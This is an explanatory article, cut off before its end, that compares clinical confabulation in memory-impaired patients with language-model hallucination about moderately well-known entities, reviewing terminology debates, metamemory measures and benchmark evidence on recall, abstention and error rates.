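# Clinical confabulation and language model hallucination about mid-frequency entities

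## What do hallucination, confabulation and metamemory mean?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state falsehoods about people, places and books as fluently as they state truths. Computer scientists call this hallucination. It resembles what neurologists and psychiatrists call confabulation, in which some patients with damaged memories sincerely report things that never happened. The ability to judge whether one has the answer is separate but relevant to both. In people, psychologists call this ability metamemory.

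Hallucination and confabulation can both involve a familiar name and a missing fact, which is one reason to compare them. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a 61-year-old man with Korsakoff syndrome who said that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur. In this syndrome, thiamine deficiency, caused in his case by heavy drinking, harms memory and learning far more than other mental abilities.

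An entity is a person, place, work or organisation that a question names. Psychologists distinguish familiarity, the sense of having met something before, from recall, the ability to produce a particular fact about it. Someone who recognises a face but can't remember the name has familiarity without recall. Something similar can happen in a language model with a mid-frequency entity, one that appeared in training often enough for the model to recognise it but too rarely for the model to recall most facts about it reliably.

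### Inside a language model

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on a large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model can state a fact about an author only to the extent that the weights make the right words likely after a question about that author, because training does not store facts as separate entries. Developers then train the model further on conversations so that it behaves as an assistant. At this stage they can also teach it abstention, which means declining to answer or responding "I don't know."

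The program writes a reply by drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens, and a number called the random seed determines which token is drawn. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs.

Between the text that goes in and the probabilities that come out lie many layers of computation. At each layer the model holds a long list of numbers for every token, the activations, and each layer adds something to the list it receives. Researchers read these activations with a probe, a simple classifier. Suppose they record the activations *h* at the end of a thousand names that the model met in training and a thousand names that they made up. The probe computes a score

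*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

and labels a name "met in training" when *s* is above zero. The researchers fit *w* and *b* on some of the names and test the probe on the rest. If it does well, the activations contain a recognition signal, a difference between entities the model has met and entities it has not.

That result is weaker than it looks, because made-up names may simply be spelled oddly, and the model may encode a difference that has no effect on its answers. To test for an effect, researchers replace the activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction under study and α sets the size of the change, let the remaining layers run, and compare the new answer with the old one. If moving the activations towards "met in training" turns "I don't know" into an invented fact, the signal helps to control the answer. A very large α can produce activations that never occur in ordinary use,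 which makes the change in the answer hard to interpret. Anthropic has extended this kind of work by locating interpretable concepts inside a model, which it calls features, and linking them into circuits that carry the computation from input to output.

### False statements and false memories

Published definitions of hallucination are inconsistent and at times contradictory, according to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (2026). It separates factual hallucinations, which conflict with verifiable knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the instructions or the source text. *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) gives an example of a faithfulness hallucination in which the user wants a dinner recipe and the model suggests lunch. A bare question about an entity has no source text, so only the factual sense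 applies, and a hallucination here is a false statement that a model gives as fact, such as an invented reference. In *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) retell a case in which a chatbot wrote up a rare disease with full citations. The titles were made up, and the catalogue numbers belonged to other papers.

Clinical confabulation is a false memory report made without intent to deceive, usually after brain damage. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, whose frontal brain damage had impaired his memory. Henry correctly said that he was married with four children. He then said he had been married for four months, although he had been married for 30 years. When asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he said they were adopted, though they were his own. He believed both false answers but had no reliable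 memory to base them on.

Henry gave his false answers in reply to questions, which makes them provoked confabulations. In this form, someone faces a question they do not know the answer to "and produces an answer anyway" (*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, 2026). Spontaneous confabulation arises without such a question. While waiting for a brain scan, a patient known as MG told a radiologist that he had only come to the hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed he needed a scan too (*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*). The friend did not exist, but the story was so plausible that the radiologist suspected nothing. Chatbots mostly produce text when someone asks them something, so provoked confabulation is the natural comparison for their errors.

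Falsity is an awkward test of confabulation. The older definitions that Michaelian (2016) collects in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* require it; Talland's, for example, is a "false verbal statement about facts". Michaelian objects that the same faulty process can sometimes produce a true answer, which is no more a memory than the false ones are. Bortolotti prefers definitions on which the claim is ill-grounded, meaning that the speaker lacks evidence for it and does not realise this. The same problem arises with language models. A model that guesses an athlete's sport will sometimes be right, and a test that only counts correct answers will score those lucky guesses as knowledge.

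### Judging one's own memory

Metamemory includes judgements made before and after recall. A feeling of knowing comes before recall and concerns whether the answer is in memory. For example, someone who cannot recall the capital of Australia may still be sure they could pick it from a list. A feeling of rightness concerns an answer that has already come to mind. If the person then thinks of "Sydney" and it immediately seems correct, their feeling of rightness is misleading, since the capital is Canberra. Researchers can similarly read a signal from a model before it has written anything, or score the answer it has given.

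De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, describe an "editor" in human memory that checks what is retrieved against earlier memories, earlier speech and the current task. When the editor fails, unchecked answers come out as confabulations. De Boer and colleagues claim that language models have no intrinsic monitoring like this, though they accept that GPT-4 and GPT-5 show a rudimentary form of it. Probes and interventions can test this claim.

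Calibration and AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measure how good such judgements are. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* explains it with weather forecasts: it rains on 30% of the days for which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect ranking.

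A toy case shows how they come apart. A model gives five answers, with these confidences:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | right |
| B | 90% | right |
| C | 85% | wrong |
| D | 80% | right |
| E | 75% | wrong |

The average confidence is 85% but only 60% of the answers are right, so the model is overconfident by 25 points. Pairing each of the three right answers with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of them (the exception is D against C), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Subtracting 25 points from every confidence would make the average match the share of right answers, but the AUROC would still be 0.83 because the order would not change. A model that gave all five answers 60% confidence would also match on average, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because a tie counts as half.

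Abstention depends heavily on the order of the confidence scores. If the model declines to answer whenever its original confidence is below 78%, it withholds one wrong answer, E, and no correct ones. Withholding C as well requires a threshold above 85%, which also withholds D, a correct answer. Subtracting a constant from every score leaves the order unchanged, so the trade-off remains.

### The quarrel over "confabulation"

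Several people began using the clinical word for AI output at about the same time. Sharda, in *Three simple examples of LLM confabulations*, credits the usage to a 2023 MIT lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In April 2023, Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* judged "confabulation" the more apt of the two psychiatric terms because the model fills gaps in its training text and does not misperceive anything. "Hallucination" was already in use for chatbots by 2022, when benchmarks sorted their replies into hallucinated and truthful ones. That predates the New York Times article of February 2023 that introduced the term for chatbots, according to a view reported in AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really 'hallucinate'?*

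In August 2023, doctors debated the terminology in letters to *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which AuntMinnie reported on. The psychiatrist Joseph Thornton argued that "confabulation" was closer to clinical usage and less stigmatising to people who do hallucinate. Teva Brender, the internist whose article had prompted the letter, agreed to drop "hallucination" but also objected to "confabulation". The word means producing a false memory without intending to deceive, and Brender wrote that talking about intention attributes lifelike properties to the software and raises the question of sentience. Within weeks, Hatem and colleagues, including Thornton, withdrew their earlier proposal of "AI confabulations" in favour of "AI misinformation", a term ChatGPT had also suggested when they asked it.

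That probably conceded too much. Saying that a model doesn't intend to deceive doesn't imply that it has any intentions, since a pocket calculator doesn't intend to deceive either. "Misinformation" also loses the one thing that made the clinical word attractive, the idea of filling a gap. A model that repeats an error from its training text is misinformed, and de Boer and colleagues expressly exclude that case from confabulation. Brender's worry has more force against the other half of the definition, false *memory*, because patients like Henry believe they are remembering.

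Two months later Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, made the fullest medical case for the word "confabulation". They argue that a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and a language model has no sensory experience. A confabulation is a mistaken reconstruction shaped by existing knowledge, expectation and context, which describes the output well. They concede that the term is less familiar and less evocative. This argument is sound, but they add a less convincing anatomical one. They say that confabulation often accompanies damage to the right hemisphere, that a language model resembles the left hemisphere working unchecked, and that a human overseer can stand in for the missing half. Kopelman's account, like the earlier studies it draws on, instead links spontaneous confabulation to damage to the frontal lobes, particularly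 their lower and inner parts. The term can still be used for language models without the anatomical comparison.

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, had a different reason for preferring the word, which is that it allows the behaviour some value. They define confabulation as an impulse to make a coherent story out of too little information, and they scored text in three benchmarks for how story-like it was. Hallucinated replies scored higher than truthful ones in all three: 0.620 against 0.518 in FaithDial, 0.658 against 0.561 in BEGIN, and 0.655 against 0.638 in HaluEval. But people wrote the original FaithDial replies, and BEGIN mixes human and machine text. Only HaluEval pairs ChatGPT's hallucinations with truthful counterparts, and there the gap is only 0.017. One-word answers such as "chauffeur" also contain little story.

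Other critics reject the whole psychiatric vocabulary. Undark objected that both words imply a malfunction, whereas a model that produces a plausible falsehood is working as its makers built it. This objection is weaker against "confabulation", because healthy people confabulate too. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson that Bortolotti discusses, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to take the one furthest to the right, then explained the choice by qualities such as softness or colour. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, go further and argue that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically. Marwala (2025), in *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'*, prefers the term "computational artifacts", to keep attention on data and design.

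Some writing, including Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, favors the term "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for truth. But if indifference to truth lies in how the model works, the term applies to correct answers as much as false ones. Wyatt (2026), in *Output first*, therefore judges the outputs themselves and finds that only some of them qualify as bullshit.

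The medical argument for "confabulation" has become more careful. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter in *NEJM AI*, still holds that "hallucination" wrongly locates the error in perception, and adds a distinction between ordinary and delusional confabulation. De Boer and colleagues also prefer "confabulation" for text models, but they see the similarity in observable behaviour, such as filling gaps and striving for coherence, and call the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different. Ordinary usage has hardly changed. For example, a medical review from November 2026 is titled *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*.

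Computer scientists have made matters worse by giving "confabulation" conflicting technical senses. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on some runs and wrongly on others. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) follows this usage. By contrast, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a confabulation as an error that survives every change made while the model is running, and uses "semantic illusion" for errors a model makes despite having the relevant information.

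The sotorasib answer is a confabulation in the first sense but cannot be one in the second, because some runs get it right. A wrong answer that never varies is a confabulation only in the second sense. If Haiku had named the ImageNet paper on every run and under every prompt, a detector that looks for disagreement between repeated answers would not have flagged it. "Hallucination" is a flawed term, but it covers both cases. Keeping "confabulation" for people also leaves open whether Haiku and Kopelman's patient went wrong in the same way.

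## Are errors most common for entities a model has seen only moderately often?

A model can abstain when a name is absent from its training data, and it can usually recall the facts about an entity that appears in thousands of training documents. When an entity appears only moderately often, the model may recognise the name but answer incorrectly. If this reasoning is right, errors should be most common for these mid-frequency entities.

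The evidence supports the parts of this argument better than the whole. Models recall less about less famous entities, and some abstain more readily on invented names than on obscure real ones. Whether errors peak for moderately common entities depends on how often the model abstains, and on whether one counts errors as a share of all questions or only of those the model answers. None of the studies that come closest to testing the idea shows a clear peak within a single model.

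### Measuring how often a model has met an entity

The most direct way to estimate how often a model has seen an entity is to count documents in its training text. In their 2023 paper *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues used a program to identify the entities in each document, then counted the documents that mention both a question's entity and its answer. For a question about the capital of Australia, these are the documents that mention both Australia and Canberra. The count is imperfect because a document can mention both without saying that Canberra is the capital, and the program can miss an entity that appears under an unusual name. A bigger obstacle is that the developers of the strongest models do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot use this method on those models.

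Most researchers therefore use Wikipedia page views. For example, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Alex Mallen and colleagues, also 2023) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, each with a page-view figure for its subject. Page views measure how often people look something up, not how much has been written about it. An actor in a new television series may attract many readers before there is much text about the actor. Page views are also counted per entity, not per fact. Marilyn Monroe's page is very popular, but far fewer documents mention her father's occupation than mention her.

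Other measures are meant to track the amount of text more closely. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, ranks Wikipedia pages by how central they are in the link network. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines seven statistics, including page views, links, page length and number of sources, and weights each by how well it indicates that a model will answer accurately. The resulting score is useful for judging how hard a question is, but using it as evidence that fame improves accuracy would be circular.

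Which entities count as moderately well known also depends on how popularity is measured. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) ranks entities by popularity and divides them into three bands. The "head" contains the few most popular entities, which together account for a third of all popularity, the "torso" accounts for the next third, and the "tail" for the rest. With audience votes as the measure, 99.94% of film titles are in the tail. With the number of recorded facts or published works, about 82% of entities are in the tail and about 15% are in the torso.

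### Fame and accuracy

Kandpal and colleagues found a strong relationship between document counts and accuracy. The open model BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 training documents mentioned both entities, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. When they deleted relevant documents from a training set and trained a new model on the rest, accuracy fell on the affected questions. This suggests that the documents themselves matter, and not just some other property of famous subjects.

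Mallen and colleagues found the same pattern with page views. They also found that larger models were better mainly on popular subjects. A small model that could look up text did better on obscure subjects than much larger models working from memory.

If a model always answers, and is more accurate about entities it has seen more often, its error rate falls steadily with no peak in the middle. For example, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorts the subjects of questions into three bands by monthly page views and classifies each answer from LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, as right or wrong. The share of wrong answers was 95% in the least-viewed band and 48% in the most-viewed band, although errors driven by real associations with the subject rose from 1% to 14%.

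Models may have low accuracy on obscure subjects because they never learned the facts in training, or because they stored the facts but the question fails to bring them out. Kandpal's and Mallen's studies could not show which explanation was right, and researchers mostly assumed the first.

### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark built to separate the two explanations. The benchmark contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two entities, and ten questions about each fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote the questions and discarded any for which a web search found more than one answer. The researchers put the questions to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, eight times each, with and without reasoning before the answer. This produced about 4.5 million responses, which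 Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded. A second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. To test whether a model has encoded this fact in its weights, the researchers show it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name appears. In one task the model continues the sentence, and in the other it answers a question about who the bassist was. Both tasks closely resemble the training text, so a model that has stored the fact should be able to produce it.

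To find out whether the model knows the fact, the researchers take the passage away. Two questions ask who the bassist was, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and one in a conversational style. Two more reverse the direction and ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. For each question *q*, the grade is the share of right answers among those the grader could mark as right or wrong:

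*g*(*q*) = right / (right + wrong)

A fact counts as encoded if *g* is above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks. It counts as known only if *g* is above 0.5 on all four of the other questions. Calderon and colleagues never allow reasoning in the passage tasks, because a model that reasons could work out an answer it had not stored.

The strongest models in the study, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning, failed to recall 26–34% of them. Larger models did better mainly because they had encoded more facts. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model had not encoded fell from 85% in the version with 1 billion weights to 23% in the version with 27 billion, while a growing share of the errors concerned facts the model had encoded.

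Popularity made much more difference to recall than to storage. The researchers compared facts from the fifth of pages with the most views and the fifth with the fewest. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro, with recall measured only on facts that it had encoded:

| Wikipedia pages | Encoded | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled when reasoning is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed fifth | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
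| Least-viewed fifth | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| Gap (points) | 5.0 | 21.3 | 12.5 |

The recall gap was substantially larger than the storage gap in 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had often failed to store the obscure facts.

Reasoning before answering helped most where recall was weakest. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts that they had not encoded. Even with reasoning, the strongest models failed to recall 11–12% of facts.

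Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why reasoning helps models recall facts. Reasoning might make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model deduce the answer from other facts, or it might bring up related material that makes the stored answer easier to retrieve. They reject the first explanation for models trained to reason, because those models became more consistent in giving the right answer, which extra variety would not achieve. Gemma models, which had to be prompted to reason, became less consistent. The researchers favor retrieval over deduction because each fact is a single step and the benefit depends heavily on whether the model has encoded it. They accept that this does not rule out deduction, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it.

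WikiProfile also shows that a model can recognise an answer it fails to recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of Wikipedia's wording, and 74.0% when the question was reversed. When the researchers offered four possible answers, reversing the question did not make it harder for any model, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed version.

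Part of the difference between storage and recall comes from their definitions, since passing one test out of two is much easier than passing four out of four. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing any single test on a popular fact and an 85% chance on an obscure one, and that the tests are independent. It would pass at least one of two tests for 99.8% of popular facts and 97.8% of obscure ones, a gap of 2 percentage points. It would pass all four for 81% and 52%, a gap of 29 points. These gaps resemble those in the table, even though the example assumes no difference between storage and recall. Tests about the same fact are not independent, so the effect is smaller in practice. Even so, the exact size of the recall gap is less certain than the finding that the strongest models have stored most obscure Wikipedia facts.

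The least-viewed pages in WikiProfile may be a good sample of mid-frequency entities. Every subject has its own Wikipedia page, so even the obscure ones probably appeared in training, and the strongest models have stored most of the facts but recall them unreliably. But WikiProfile can't show whether errors are most common for these entities, because the popularity analysis covers only the most-viewed and least-viewed pages, the models are prompted only for an answer, and replies that don't attempt one are excluded from the grades.

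### When errors peak in the middle

Abstention can be added to the picture with simple arithmetic. Let *A* be the share of questions that a model answers, and *R* the share of those answers that are right. The number of wrong answers per question is then

*W* = *A*(1 − *R*)

The following figures are invented to show how this works:

| Entity | *A* | *R* | Wrong per question | Wrong per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
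| Rare | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5% | 99% |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.30 | 56% | 70% |
| Famous | 0.99 | 0.95 | 5% | 5% |

Errors per question peak sharply for mid-frequency entities. The model is almost always wrong when it answers about rare entities, but it seldom answers. If it answered every question and *R* stayed the same, *W* would equal 1 − *R*, and the peak would disappear because the errors per question would be 99%, 70% and 5%. The peak also disappears if we count errors per answer, as the last column shows.

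*R* would probably fall if the model had to answer everything, because a model that abstains sensibly skips the questions it is most likely to get wrong. If every extra answer were wrong, the middle figure would rise from 70% to 76%, but errors would still be most common for rare entities.

The number of errors per question measures how many falsehoods a model will produce across a set of questions. Someone who already has an answer about an obscure composer needs the number of errors per answer, which measures how likely that answer is to be wrong. By that measure, answers about the most obscure subjects are the most likely to be wrong.

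Errors can peak in the middle even if the model often answers questions about unfamiliar names. With the other figures unchanged, errors on rare entities stay below the middle figure as long as *A* × 0.99 is less than 0.56, meaning the model answers fewer than about 57% of questions about them. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six models on concepts that do not exist, for which every substantive answer is wrong. Llama 3.1 8B gave such answers 7.3% of the time and Gemma 3 did so 73.3% of the time. If models treat rare names like invented ones, Llama could show a middle peak in this example but Gemma could not. The assumed 5% is therefore close to the lowest rate among the six models, not a typical one. *PhantomBench* also found that models that abstain more on invented concepts tend to abstain more on real ones, which would lower the middle figure too.

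### Looking for the peak in real models

A proper test would give one abstaining model the same kinds of question about invented, obscure, moderately known and famous entities, and report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each. *Head-to-Tail* comes fairly close, although its models are old. Sun and colleagues asked about 18,000 questions from templates, such as who wrote a particular book, and told the models to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence. The last column here divides the wrong answers by all attempted answers:

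| Model and questions | Band | Right | Wrong | Unsure or blank | Wrong per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all | Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 37% |
| GPT-4, all | Torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 37% |
| GPT-4, all | Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |
| GPT-4, films | Head | 59.3% | 14.8% | 25.9% | 20% |
| GPT-4, films | Torso | 55.0% | 16.9% | 28.1% | 24% |
| GPT-4, films | Tail | 10.9% | 14.7% | 74.4% | 57% |
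| Llama 2 70B, all | Head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B, all | Torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 71% |
| Llama 2 70B, all | Tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86% |

GPT-4 made the most errors per question about the most popular entities, because it abstained more often as popularity fell. Llama 2 abstained on slightly more than half of the questions in every popularity band, so its errors rose as entities became more obscure. Frequent abstention evidently doesn't make errors peak for moderately popular entities unless the model abstains mainly on unfamiliar ones.

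On the film questions, GPT-4's error rate has a very small peak in the middle. It is 2.1 points higher for the torso than for the head, but with about 1,000 questions in each band, the standard error of that difference is roughly 1.6 points, so chance could easily account for it. Across all the questions, at least 14 of the study's 16 models made the most errors in either the head or the tail.

These results don't rule out a peak, because the bands are broad. GPT-4 was right on 55% of the torso films and 59% of the head films, so the torso differs only slightly from the head. The tail ranges from minor films that a model may well recognise to titles that are probably absent from its training data. If errors peak among the minor films, an average over the whole tail would hide it.

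*HalluLens* uses narrower bands. It takes pages that Wikipedia's editors have marked as good, divides them into ten groups by their place in the network of links, and draws 500 pages from each. Llama and Claude models abstained more often on the most obscure group. When Llama 3.1 405B did answer, its error rate was fairly constant across the groups. For obscure pages, then, *A* falls while 1 − *R* stays about the same, so errors per question should fall too. GPT-4o, which abstained on only about 4% of questions, was wrong more often about obscure pages. Neither pattern suggests a middle peak, though pages marked as good are unlikely to concern something a model has never seen.

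Another experiment in *HalluLens* asked models about invented businesses and events in real places, and grouped the places by how often books mention them. The paper reports that models accepted the inventions least often for places mentioned moderately often, but then explains why models near the edge of their knowledge should abstain less and hallucinate more for those same places. Because the explanation contradicts the reported result, the experiment should not count as evidence for or against a peak.

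The best evidence for the argument comes from *HalluHard* (2026), which compares invented works with obscure real ones. The real works were paintings by lesser-known artists in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Questions about both used the same templates, such as who created a work or in what year. Models abstained more on the invented works and gave more false answers about the real ones. *HalluHard* calls the obscure works a "dangerous middle zone" because the model has seen some trace of them in training, which encourages guessing by giving a guess some chance of being right.

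This supports the claim that errors rise from unknown to slightly known entities. The experiment has only 50 questions in each category, and it includes no famous works, so it does not show that errors fall again for well-known entities. Invented titles may also sound wrong for reasons unrelated to frequency. Other studies find that errors fall from obscure to famous subjects. Combining the two findings gives the predicted curve, but they come from different models and different questions.

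Some capable models may not abstain selectively enough for a peak to appear. *CoLoTa* (2025) tests commonsense reasoning about popular and obscure entities. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o were less accurate on the obscure entities but answered almost as often. If *A* hardly changes, errors increase with obscurity. These questions require reasoning as well as recall, so the models might abstain more when asked only for a date or a name. *HalluHard* found that GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure works, so the shape of the curve may also depend on a model's settings.

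It is therefore reasonable to predict that errors will peak at mid-frequency entities for models that abstain mainly on unfamiliar names, but not for models that answer nearly everything.

### Studies in which frequency explains little

Two studies from 2026 found that fame or frequency did little to explain errors, but both weaken the argument less than they first appear to. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two similar scientists. Each question gave both names and a description that fitted both scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one out. The researchers scored each scientist's fame from the views, length and external links of their Wikipedia page. In 61.3% of the 2,925 questions, the wrong choice was the more famous scientist.

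The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was more famous than the right one, whereas a simple preference for famous names should have led to more. GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting was wrong on 8.2% of these questions and 13.5% of the others. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a low setting, the figures were 17.4% and 34.2%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from particular associations, such as one between a scientist and an award, and not from a general preference for fame.

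The result fits well with the earlier findings on popularity. To reject the wrong scientist, the model must recall that the final fact does not fit them, which is more likely if it has learned a lot about that scientist. Every model also made errors less often when at least one of the two scientists was in the top 1% for fame. Because the model had to pick a name, the experiment does not show when models abstain or whether errors are most common for moderately well-known entities.

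*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on SNOMED CT, a catalogue that gives every clinical concept a numerical code. The models had to supply the codes for phrases marked in hospital discharge summaries. Between 14% and 19% of the codes they gave did not exist. The correlation between how common a concept was and how often the models invented a code for it was only −0.0386. The models invented codes slightly more often for rarer concepts, but frequency accounted for about 0.15% of the variation.

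However, Born and colleagues counted how often concepts appeared in 100,000 discharge summaries, not in the models' training data. A diagnosis can be common in hospital notes but rarely appear in training text next to its SNOMED code, and a model would need to see the two together to learn the pairing. The correlation is also unsuited to finding a peak in the middle, because it measures only a straight-line trend. If inventions increased from rare to moderately frequent concepts and then decreased for frequent ones, the two trends could cancel out and leave a correlation close to zero.

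## When do patients confabulate, and when do they say "I don't know"?

How many false statements a language model makes depends on both what it can recall and when it abstains, and the same is true of people with damaged memories. Most patients who confabulate say "I don't know" to many questions they can't answer, and nearly always to questions about invented people and places. This contradicts an old view that they invent something whenever they find a gap in memory. Patients confabulate mainly about their own lives, often by mistaking a familiar routine for a particular event.

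### Who confabulates

Confabulation is classically associated with Korsakoff's syndrome, but it occurs in many other conditions. In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Gianfranco Dalla Barba and Valentina La Corte list burst aneurysms, encephalitis, head injury, Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia. Researchers have reported confabulation after damage to more than 20 brain areas.

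Most confabulations sound reasonable. When a doctor asked CA, a 67-year-old patient, how her illness had begun, she said that her throat had been too sore for her to swallow, that she couldn't go to school and that her mother had called the doctor. Someone who didn't know her age would have no reason to doubt the story. Dalla Barba and La Corte put bizarre or fantastic confabulations at less than 5% of all confabulations.

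Fantastic confabulations are rare. Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, studied 29 patients with amnesia. One claimed to be a spy and said that armed soldiers had landed a helicopter in his garden the day before. Ten others acted on their false beliefs. One of the ten tried to leave for the airport, and another believed he had to arrange a funeral for his wife and daughter, who were alive and regularly visited him.

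### The Confabulation Battery

Since listeners usually can't recognise a confabulation by its content, researchers need questions with answers they can check. Many use the Confabulation Battery, which Dalla Barba developed from work he published in 1993. Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues (2016), in *A longitudinal study of confabulation*, describe a version with 165 questions, 15 in each of 11 domains:

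| Domain | Content or example |
|---|---|
| Personal facts | Age, address, number of children |
| Personal events | Episodes from the patient's life |
| Orientation | Present date, time and place |
| Personal plans | "What are you going to do tomorrow?" |
| "Don't know", personal | "Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?" |
| Word meanings | Definitions from a standard vocabulary test |
| Recent public knowledge | People and events in the news in the last ten years |
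| Public knowledge, 1940–1990 | "What happened in Paris in May 1968?" |
| Public knowledge, before 1900 | "What happened in 1789?" |
| Public future | The next ten years' most important medical breakthrough |
| "Don't know", general | "What did Marilyn Monroe's father do?" |

Researchers mark each answer as correct, wrong, "I don't know" or a confabulation, and check answers about personal events with the patient's relatives. The two "don't know" domains use questions that healthy people can't normally answer, so "I don't know" counts as correct. *The confabulation battery* (Dalla Barba, 2018) provides results from healthy French and Italian participants for comparison.

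A wrong answer about the present date or time counts as a confabulation if it is off by more than five years, one season, two months, ten days of the month, three days of the week or four hours. Kopelman's patient C, who said that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur, was in hospital in the early 2000s. He gave the year as 1976 and the month as December when it was August, and both answers are confabulations by these limits.

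In the other domains, which have no such limits, raters mark a minor distortion as wrong and a major discrepancy as a confabulation. For example, they counted it as a confabulation when a hospital patient in a wheelchair said he was going to work the next day. Dalla Barba and colleagues accept that the line between the two is arbitrary, although four raters working independently agreed on every answer. Their agreement shows that they applied the same standard, but another team could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

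This scoring makes it hard to compare patients with language models. If a patient said the capital of Australia was Sydney, a rater might well mark the answer as an error rather than a confabulation, whereas the same answer from a model is a hallucination. A fair comparison on factual questions would have to add patients' wrong answers to their confabulations.

Another weakness of the "don't know" questions is that a patient who said "I don't know" to everything would get full marks on them. Admitting ignorance is a sign of good judgement only if the patient also answers the questions they can. The 13 patients in the 2016 study seem to have done this to some extent, since they did well on the "don't know" questions and also gave many correct answers about basic personal facts.

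### The case against gap-filling

Confabulators don't confabulate in every domain in which their memory is poor, and they usually admit that they don't know what they did on March 13, 1985, or who was president of Mexico in 1975. Dalla Barba and La Corte say the data have refuted the view of Karl Bonhoeffer, Arnold Pick and other early psychiatrists that patients confabulate to fill gaps in memory and so avoid embarrassment. If that view were right, patients should answer whenever memory fails them.

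Invented names provide a cleaner test, because no patient can have any memory of them. Nahum and colleagues asked 25 of their patients about 15 real and 15 invented people, places and words. The invented ones included "Princess Lolita", a place called Bleumont and a thing called a "watercove". Twenty patients never offered an answer about an invented item. The other five gave 15 answers in total, so the group answered 4% of the questions about invented items.

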